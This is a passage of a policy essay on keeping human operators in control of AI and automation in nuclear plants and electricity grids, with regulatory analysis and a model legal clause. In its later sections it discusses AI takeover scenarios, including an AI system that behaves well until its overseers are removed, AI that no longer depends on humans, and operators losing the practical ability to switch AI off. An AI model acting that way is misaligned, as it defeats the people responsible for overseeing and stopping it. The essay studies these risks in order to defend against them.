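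Other relays disconnect customers when frequency falls too low. In Texas, the first group cuts off about 5 percent of demand at 59.3 hertz. During the February 2021 storm, frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, so the operators' manual blackouts took effect just before the automatic ones would have. NERC standards require this automatic load shedding across the continent.

Some dangers are specific to one part of the grid. If a region exports a lot of hydroelectric power over two lines and one fails, the other may overload. An automatic "remedial action scheme" can immediately disconnect some of the generators. NERC requires the reliability coordinator to review such a scheme before a company puts it into service, so people examine the decision in advance instead of approving each use.

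Automatic generation control handles the smaller, constant mismatches between supply and demand. Every few seconds, software at the balancing authority calculates the "area control error". Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − 60)

B is a negative number that represents how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Suppose B is −200, the area is exporting 1,000 megawatts instead of the scheduled 1,100, and frequency is 59.98 hertz. The first part of the formula gives −100 and the second gives −40, so the area is 140 megawatts short and the software signals power plants to produce more.

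A grid control system that calculates instructions for power plants every four seconds makes 10,800 calculations in a twelve-hour shift. No operator could telephone that many instructions to the plants. The operator can watch the results, change which plants take part, or suspend the system if its data are bad.

| Automatic action | Typical timing | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Relay disconnects a faulty line | About 0.1 seconds | Finds out why and restores it |
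| Relays cut off customers at low frequency | Under a second | Reconnects them when it is safe |
| Control rods drop into a reactor | 2 to 3 seconds | Confirms it, or does it by hand |
| Generation control adjusts power plants | Every few seconds | Supervises, and can suspend it |
| Backup diesel generators start | About 10 seconds | Starts them if they fail to |
| Dispatch software sets plants' output | Every 5 minutes | Supervises, and in some regions approves |

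Simple automation can make serious mistakes. In the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected a line that had no short circuit, because its high current and low voltage resembled one. Losing that line put events beyond the operators' control. In August 2016, wildfire smoke and heat caused faults on lines in southern California, and solar plants producing nearly 1,200 megawatts stopped. Many of their electronic converters had wrongly registered a brief distortion in the voltage as a dangerous fall in frequency. Engineers fixed both problems by changing settings, which they could do because they could find out exactly which rule the equipment had followed.

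### The NRC's levels of AI autonomy

NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation follows predefined rules, as a reactor protection system does. In an autonomous system, both the action and its timing come from an algorithm trained on data. The plan then sets out five provisional levels:

- **Level 0:** no AI.
- **Level 1, insight:** AI helps with planning or guidance that cannot affect safety or control.
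- **Level 2, collaboration:** AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person checks them and carries them out.
- **Level 3, operation:** AI makes decisions and acts on them while a person supervises.
- **Level 4, fully autonomous:** AI runs the system without relying on human intervention or oversight.

A conventional protection system is at level 0, even though it acts without anyone's approval. The NRC expects to examine higher levels more closely, because they rely less on people. The distinction between levels 2 and 3 may be less clear in practice. If an operator approves every recommendation after a glance, the system is nominally at level 2, but the AI is in effect making the decisions.

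### AI at nuclear plants

Most of the AI that plants have described publicly is at level 1. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search the plant's technical documents. Blue Wave AI Labs has supplied Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, with software that helps engineers decide how much fuel to load by predicting how a reactor core will behave over a fuel cycle.

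The agendas for the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list similar work. Westinghouse presented tools for arranging fuel in the core and for visual inspections, Duke Energy covered the paperwork for renewing plant licences, and Constellation described AI-assisted engineering. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that nuclear plants used AI mostly for work that is not safety-related.

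Bye (2026), a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, distinguishes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* between systems that directly influence the plant in real time and those that engineers use offline. Many companies already use machine learning offline to decide when equipment needs maintenance. Engineers have time to check that advice, though a mistake can still leave a hidden fault for operators to discover later.

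Bye considers some uses of AI inside the control loop more plausible than others. A chemical company has tested a trained program that controls the level of liquid in a tank. If such a program has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it thoroughly, and a separate safety system can deal with its failures. Bye does not think the emergency shutdown system is ready for AI. The problem with language models that help operators sort alarms or diagnose a fault is reliability. A model that is right 94 percent of the time might be useful in an office, but Bye notes that nuclear control needs failure rates nearer one in a million.

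That comparison is a good reason not to let a language model control a safety system on its own. It is a weaker objection to using one for advice, because the crew is also far less reliable than that. The relevant test is whether the crew makes fewer serious mistakes with the model than without it.

### What the NRC says about AI in control functions

The NRC has no rule specifically for AI and sees little need for one. The NRC commissioned a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which are documents describing acceptable ways to comply. In November 2026 its website still described the framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas needing clearer guidance. (The agency now often writes "super intelligence" instead of AI, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*, both terms refer to the same technologies.)

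Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist, reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that agency staff considered nine options for addressing the gaps and preferred various kinds of guidance, chosen to suit each use. New regulation and doing nothing were among the four options they liked least. Dennis also acknowledged that without guidance, both companies and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

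*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock application for AI in a safety role, which the NRC worked on with two national laboratories to prepare for real ones. In May 2026 the NRC was also developing a way to evaluate machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. A tool would get more scrutiny if the equipment matters more to safety, if the tool predicts failures instead of only describing readings, if its errors could do more harm, or if its method is new.

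Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* is only partly fair in accusing the agency of contradicting itself by calling its rules sufficient while having none for AI. A plant that installs AI must still meet the rules for any other equipment, and those are strict for safety systems. But the rules don't establish how much testing is enough for a program whose behaviour comes from training data. Participants in an international project led by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have narrowed the question slightly by concluding that an AI system's ability to explain its output does not by itself justify uses with serious safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

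### AI in grid control centres

Forecasting is the most established use. Grid companies use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Britain's National Energy System Operator, for example, uses a solar forecast developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix. A bad forecast can leave operators short of generation, but they still have time to correct the shortfall.

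Generative AI has been tested on work a little closer to the control desk. In 2025 California's grid operator began a pilot of Genie, a program from the company OATI that reads and summarises reports of planned equipment outages, which staff had previously searched by hand. PJM has worked with Google on software to speed up the study of requests to connect new power plants, though this is planning work.

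ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the company that runs the Texas grid, proposes giving operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster. PJM has been cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported "enormous potential" but said the company did not expect to achieve it overnight. At an October 2026 PJM meeting on applying AI to its work, a board member called for "responsible optimism" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

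Government money may bring AI further into operations. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to help manage the grid and support operators in real time.

In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. It treats AI mainly as support for system operators, who remain responsible for decisions. The paper is not binding, and NERC does not appear to have a reliability standard specifically for AI.

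Some advanced software already controls equipment directly, but most of it is not AI as the NRC uses the term. The French grid company RTE has developed local controllers that can switch equipment and reduce wind output to relieve overloaded lines without waiting for a dispatcher. They calculate the best action from a model of the local grid, so engineers can check the basis for each action more easily than with a trained neural network.

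### Does any rule forbid a program from giving the order?

In general, no. Operator licensing and certification restrict which people may do the work, and they do not reach software that does it instead.

The ban on unlicensed people manipulating a reactor's controls has never prevented automatic systems from moving control rods. Paragraph (j) of section 50.54 comes closer to restricting software. It requires a licensed operator's consent for the use of other equipment that affects the reactor's power, and its wording is not limited to equipment that people operate. This helps explain why Part 53 makes an exception for load following. But an operator can consent by leaving an automatic system switched on.

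The review that the NRC commissioned from Southwest Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about the agency's rules as a whole. It found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides, many of which assume that a person will carry out a test or other task. But most of the underlying rules require only that somebody or something complete the task, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Radiation protection is an exception, since some of its tasks require certified professionals.

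The grid rules are even looser. PER-003-2, the credentials standard, doesn't reserve any commands for certified operators. In Texas, dispatch software calculates how much each power plant should produce and sends the instructions at least every five minutes. PJM uses similar software, but its dispatchers approve the results before the instructions are sent. Both arrangements are legal, although a system operator who gave the same instructions by telephone would need a certificate.

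Other rules do constrain the software. A nuclear plant needs the NRC's permission for a change that creates a new kind of malfunction or makes an accident more than minimally more likely, so it would probably need permission to install an AI controller. NERC's cybersecurity standards require the most important grid control centres to test software changes before installing them. These rules address the risk that a program will break or come under attack, but they don't require a test of its judgement like the simulator exam the NRC gives to candidates.

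### Bainbridge's ironies

If software may give the orders, the human safeguard is the operator who supervises it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that safeguard is weak. Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

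An operator who takes over from automation needs skills she no longer practises and an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators at some plants came in fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly gets no such preparation, and she is probably taking over because something unusual has happened.

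The first generation of operators to supervise automation may cope well because they used to do the job by hand. Their successors will not have that experience, so good results in the early years of automation are weak evidence that the arrangement will keep working.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This argument applies especially well to AI.

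### What the experiments found

In the 1940s, after radar operators began missing submarines, Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

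In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people supervise an automatic system. Their 24 participants flew a simple aircraft simulator and managed its fuel while the system detected and corrected engine faults, occasionally missing one. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it kept changing. In a further experiment, participants who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the missed faults.

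This suggests that boredom is only part of the problem. When people have other work to do, they sensibly pay less attention to a machine that seems dependable, so they miss its rare failures.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students in a flight simulation a computer aid that was usually right, while others used only the instruments. When the aid did not flag a problem, 59 percent of responses from students using it were correct, compared with 97 percent from those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

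These studies tested students in laboratories, not licensed operators, and none of the tasks closely resembles control room work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a more similar task, a simulated industrial process, in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). An automated aid diagnosed faults for 24 participants, who could check its advice against other readings. Many checked too little, and some followed a wrong diagnosis.

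Evidence from real operators is less clear. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find that more automation made them worse at handling its failures. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of that effect. Professional training and teamwork may well reduce the problem. But crews in simulator studies are alert and expect trouble, so the results may not apply to ordinary night shifts like those at Peach Bottom, where operators fell asleep.

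### How designers respond

Morrow and Hughes Green, both psychologists at the NRC, accept most of this diagnosis in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026). They expect operators of highly automated reactors to have little to do for long periods, then a sudden surge of work. They want displays that show the automation's goals, in addition to the task analysis and simulator trials that NRC reviewers already ask for.

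Better displays should help, but they can't explain everything. Bye distinguishes between showing how a system works internally, which is probably impossible for much modern AI, and showing the reasons for its conclusions. The reasons are more useful to an operator in a hurry, but they can be persuasive even when they are wrong, so the display should also show the underlying readings.

Another response is to design a plant that doesn't need the operator's help, which is the strongest answer for a small reactor that cools itself. However, *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), a report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, notes that no reliable operating data yet support the claim that passive safety and automation justify smaller crews. Bye also expects some design assumptions to prove false, however good the technology, and so wants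 people to remain in the loop. The grid has no equivalent of a self-cooling reactor, because a person or machine must always balance supply and demand.

Designers can also give operators more to do. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants who took back manual control for ten minutes were better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. In what he calls a wild idea, Bye suggests having a language model mix good and bad advice to keep operators thinking. That would be reckless in a live control room, because an operator might act on the bad advice. Airport security uses a safer version, in which software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

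Training can expose operators to failures without that risk. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully, though still not always enough. Suppose a control-room AI gives an operator 20 recommendations a shift, and one in a thousand is dangerously wrong. If she works 130 shifts a year, she will see two or three dangerous recommendations among 2,600. A day in the simulator could show her more than that, and her instructors would know whether she caught them.

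## What could a law keeping humans in control of AI borrow from these rules?

A law to keep people in control of AI-run infrastructure could borrow, with few changes, the rules that set staffing numbers and require operators to be present and regularly retested. It would have to rewrite the rules on who may give orders, because those apply only to people. It should also reject a principle now central to reactor regulation, that a machine may have fewer operators if it is shown to work safely without them.

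### Seven devices and three cases

Suppose the company that runs a regional grid buys an AI system. The company could dismiss its operators and let the system dispatch power alone. It could keep the operators but let the system select what appears on their screens and recommend each action. Or the operators could have good information and full authority but approve every recommendation without checking it. The table shows where each legal device would help.

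| Device | AI replaces the operators | AI informs and advises them | They approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | No | A little | A little |
| Reserved action | Yes, if the ban covers software | No | No |
| Number on shift | Yes | If the crew could manage without the AI | Hardly |
| Required place | Yes | If the room has separate instruments | No |
| Authority to stop the machine | Only if somebody remains to use it | Yes, with a working fallback | Hardly |
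| Recurrent examination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Licensing operators would not stop a company from replacing them with software, which needs no licence. Where operators remain, a licence shows that they knew the job when they qualified and gives them some standing to refuse bad advice. That standing is stronger if they keep the licence when a company dismisses them for ignoring the AI system, as grid operators keep their NERC certificates when they lose a job.

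Reserving actions for qualified people does more, but the law can't reserve everything. If software dispatches 100 power plants every five minutes, it sends 14,400 instructions in a twelve-hour shift. An operator would need 240 hours to spend a minute on each. A workable list would contain a few rare and serious actions, such as cutting off customers. Even then, the rule determines only who takes the action. It doesn't help if the AI system has selected the facts the operator sees, or if she acts whenever it recommends that she should.

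A minimum crew size is the simplest protection against AI replacing human operators, because an inspector can count the people on shift. When those operators rely on AI advice, the rule's value depends on how the regulator sets the minimum. If two people can supervise the AI system but it takes five to run the grid without it, a minimum of two leaves the company with too few people to switch the system off.

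Adding people helps least when they all approve every recommendation. If two operators each miss 30 percent of bad recommendations, and their errors are independent, only 9 percent will get past both. But two people reading the same misleading screen do not make independent errors, and nearly 30 percent could still get past both.

Requiring operators to be in a particular place stops a company from replacing its crew with someone on call. The equipment they use also matters, because an operator at another site depends on communications links and software that the AI system might affect, while one beside a hard-wired switch does not. A reader of Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, suggested a similar rule that would let only on-site operators control repair robots. Another reader replied that nobody can easily tell whether a robot has a wireless link to the internet.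 The rule is easier to enforce in a control room, where an operator's absence is visible.

The authority to stop the machine is harder to use on a grid than at a reactor. Operators can shut down a reactor and leave it off, but a grid must keep running after they switch off the AI system that dispatches it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work, and tested changeover procedures would all make switching off the AI system less disruptive. Without them, an operator who distrusts the system may have to leave it running to avoid a blackout.

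Regular examinations suit both cases in which operators stay. In a simulator, an examiner can switch off the AI system to see whether the crew can run the grid. The examiner can also plant bad recommendations and count how many the operators catch. An operator who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate of about 14 percent, since someone with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. If 30 operators take the same test and catch all 600 errors, their average miss rate is probably below 0.5 percent, at least for the kinds of error in the test and when operators know they are being tested.

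Inspectors can check the logs as well as whether the required operators are present. If an operator approved 500 recommendations in a shift and typically took three seconds over each, she can't have checked them properly. A low rate of refusals is harder to interpret, since the AI system may have been right. Inspectors missed the sleeping crews at Peach Bottom, so staff also need a safe way to report what happens on night shifts.

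### Why good performance should not shrink the crew

Reactor rules exist to prevent accidents, so they can reduce human duties when a company shows that the reactor is safe without them, as Part 53 does. Much of the evidence for a reactor's safety comes from physical properties, such as how fast heat escapes through the vessel, that stay the same whether or not anyone is testing them.

A rule against AI misbehaviour has to account for a system that might work well for a long time and then act against its operators' wishes. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that researchers have already observed AI systems acting as if they had goals, and that those goals can differ from what their developers intended. If the law let a company dismiss its crew after five good years, such a system would have a reason to behave well until the people who could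 stop it were gone.

Five years without a serious fault is limited evidence even about ordinary, random faults. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a system with that record could still average one serious fault every 20 months.

A regulator could later reduce the duties based on the worst harm the system could do, regardless of its record. If separate equipment prevents an AI system from changing output by more than 50 megawatts, and the grid holds 1,500 megawatts in reserve, one supervisor may be enough. The proposed Part 57 uses a radiation limit in much the same way.

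Two papers on AI in critical infrastructure support limits of this sort. For irreversible or safety-critical actions, *SoK* (2026) recommends that AI authority be limited, observable and reversible by default, with people able to take over. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) accepts greater autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and it would leave high-consequence decisions to people. Both papers' limits would still apply to a system with a good record.

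### The AI-safety case for keeping people

Some writers on AI risk value human workers in critical physical operations because an AI system that depends on people could not harm or discard them as easily. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI. Among other things, it would have to gain control of key physical systems and survive without people to support it. Operators who can disconnect it from the grid would make it harder for the AI to gain that control.

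In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, partly because robots are expensive to repair and a mine in Chile still needs someone on site.

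Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people and wants researchers to track that number as it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers might be enough for an AI takeover. Control-room crews are a tiny part of the total, so a staffing law would hardly change that number, but the crews matter because of what they can switch off.

Lee also describes a possible society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and get their instructions through earpieces. Lee hopes people would refuse, but thinks such a society could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace the workers. It would still need many people on site, but they would control nothing. A law that only required people to be on site would permit this.

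Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out when people keep real leverage. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive, so people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. In the model, an AI that cares nothing for people might still agree to leave them that much, for either of two reasons:

- It would lose more than a quarter of its productivity without them. (The threshold is higher if sustaining human work and institutions takes more than a quarter of resources.)
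- It doesn't need them at all, but they could cost it more than a quarter of what it could produce.

Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to weaken as AI becomes more capable. If they do, requiring operators could provide more time, but AI systems would still need acceptable goals.

A staffing law also creates a weak kind of dependence on people. If an AI system could run the grid alone and only the law keeps people there, the system doesn't need them in Mohseni's sense. The dependence becomes physical if a person has to renew the system's connection to the grid by hand at regular intervals to keep it from lapsing. A missed renewal should disconnect only the AI system and leave the grid running, or one sick operator could cause a blackout.

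In Mohseni's model, people can lose out when AI competes with them for land, energy and materials. According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett has argued the other side, that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That may be true of deliberate attacks, but AI can compete with people for resources without being hostile to them.

Lawmakers have reason to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that companies will need more AI to keep up with operations that AI already runs, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. Grid companies still employ people who can work without AI. If a law came after those people retired, companies would have to rebuild their skills before they could comply.

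### A clause for AI dispatch on a regional grid

A clause for an AI system that dispatches power on a regional grid could read:

1. A balancing authority may let an AI system control the grid only while at least two qualified operators are present.
2. Only a qualified operator may cut off customers, change the limits on the AI system, or restart it after an operator has stopped it. No software may do these things, except protective equipment that follows fixed settings.
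3. Any qualified operator who is present may stop the AI system without permission. It must also stop if no operator renews its authority by hand at least once an hour. Dispatch must then pass to a tested method that does not use it.
4. "Control" means sending, changing or blocking an instruction that alters the output of a power plant, the flow on a line or the supply to customers, even if a person approves the instruction.
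5. "Present" means in the control room, with no other duties, and with displays and a stop switch that work without the AI system.
6. "Qualified" means a human being who holds a NERC certificate and who, within the past year, has passed an independent examiner's test of running that grid without the AI system and detecting its errors.
7. The regulator may not relax these duties because the AI system has performed well. In an emergency it may relax them for up to 30 days, and must publish how companies used the relief.

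Without the last words of the definition of "control", a company could install an "approve" button and say that its operators controlled the grid. But the definition does not cover software that only makes forecasts. If a trained model overestimates demand by 1,000 megawatts, ordinary dispatch software may start unneeded power plants, even though the model has sent no instruction.

A law that counted forecasts as "control" would cover most control centres, because machine-learning forecasts are already common. A narrower law could require a second forecast from unrelated software and an alert to operators when the two conflict.

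The clause also needs a definition of "AI system". A definition limited to models trained on data would probably leave out the dispatch software that Texas already uses. That exclusion seems right for software whose calculations engineers can check. But the definition would also give companies a reason to describe a trained model as an ordinary optimisation program, so the regulator would need access to the software.

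The word "present" rules out supervising from home or spending the night on paperwork. The separate displays protect operators from an AI system that controls what they see. The definition can't require attention in a way that anyone could check. The hourly renewal would expose a crew that slept for most of a shift, but a bored operator can renew the system's authority without looking at anything else.

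Keeping two people in the room takes about three on shift, to allow for breaks. Under the staffing assumptions used earlier for reactors, three posts need 17 people and cost $3.4 million a year, or about 8 cents per megawatt-hour on a grid with average demand of 5,000 megawatts. A reader of Understanding AI objected that Lee's broader proposal, that people keep control of the physical world, would sacrifice large gains in productivity. That objection is strong for mines and warehouses but much weaker for a control room, where a few people oversee a large amount of output.

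The definition of "qualified" requires a practical test on the operator's own grid in front of an outsider, which the NERC examination lacks. If an examiner spent a whole day on each of the 17 operators at a control centre, she could cover about a dozen centres a year. But examiners can plant only errors they have thought of, and a major software update could make last month's test irrelevant. A fuller definition would require a new test after such an update.

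The end dates and reporting duties in the emergency power come from the 2020 pandemic relief. The clause leaves one large question to the regulator, which would have to set the limits on the AI system mentioned in the second paragraph.

### The European Union's Article 14

The European Union has already passed a general duty of human oversight. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable those people, as appropriate, to:

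- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 relies mainly on one of the seven devices, the authority to stop the machine. It requires no personal licence, fixed workplace or repeated examination. It sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. A grid company could satisfy much of the article with one well-informed operator, even if that operator approves everything the system proposes.

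The Act covers AI systems that serve as "safety components" in supplying electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes these as components whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. An AI system that dispatches power would seem to fit, since its failure could black out a city. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A company could argue that its dispatch system isn't a safety component because the grid can't function without it, which would put the most important system outside the rule. A regulator might well reject that argument, but clearer wording would prevent it.

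Grid companies don't have to comply yet. The duty was due to cover critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in machinery and other products that separate EU safety laws cover, it applies from 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

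### Objections from legal scholars

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two basic flaws. People generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable by promising oversight, and they shift blame onto the people who operate the algorithms. Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

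The experiments on supervising automation support Green's first point. Reactor regulation offers a partial answer, because NuScale had to test real crews before the NRC accepted a smaller crew size. A law could likewise forbid AI dispatch until crews have caught a set share of the AI's errors in a simulator.

Green's second point is harder to answer. Even the clause above could make a dangerous AI system seem acceptable because two qualified people are watching it. The regulator should therefore decide separately whether to approve the system, assuming that operators will miss some of its mistakes.

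*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related error, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to correct it, without considering how the two will affect each other. The paper recommends that lawmakers state what the person is for and then regulate the people, the machine and the organisation together. It neither favours nor opposes automation in general.

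They count the NRC's reactor rules among the successes. After Three Mile Island, the agency required certain applicants to design control rooms around current knowledge of how people perceive and decide, and its guidelines on the subject run to 563 pages. US railway rules go further in one respect by requiring designers of some train-control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. A law on AI dispatch could copy this by having operators run part of the grid themselves for half an hour each shift.

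A fallback can introduce new dangers. The captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* distrusted a faulty new navigation system and used it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Grid operators who switch off an AI system need to know which safeguards they lose by doing so.

Crootof and colleagues also list the purposes a person can serve. Some people correct errors, some take over when the machine fails, and some usefully slow it down. Others are there to save a job or to absorb the blame. Much of the criticism of human oversight concerns error correction, which people do badly. The AI-safety argument for human control relies more on people's ability to take over. An operator who overlooks most bad recommendations could still keep the power on after a colleague stops the AI system, if she has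 practised doing so.

They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid, because it made providers responsible for design and told users to follow the instructions, leaving nobody responsible for the person and machine together. The final Act partly fixes this. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The Act still sets no specific limits on those people's workload or fatigue. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure also assess their own compliance, whereas the NRC must license a reactor before it runs.

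*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that the law distinguish between kinds of oversight and stop scapegoating people for failures beyond their control. If a company gives an operator three seconds to review each recommendation, the company should be held responsible for what she misses. This is increasingly important in the United States. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in federal and state policy on government AI.

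Lobel (2024) makes the opposite complaint in *Automation Rights*, that lawmakers keep demanding a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Lobel is probably right about routine dispatch, and a law that made people approve every instruction could make the grid less reliable. The model clause lets the AI system handle routine dispatch and keeps people for the rare occasions when they need to switch it off, which a good average record can't rule out.
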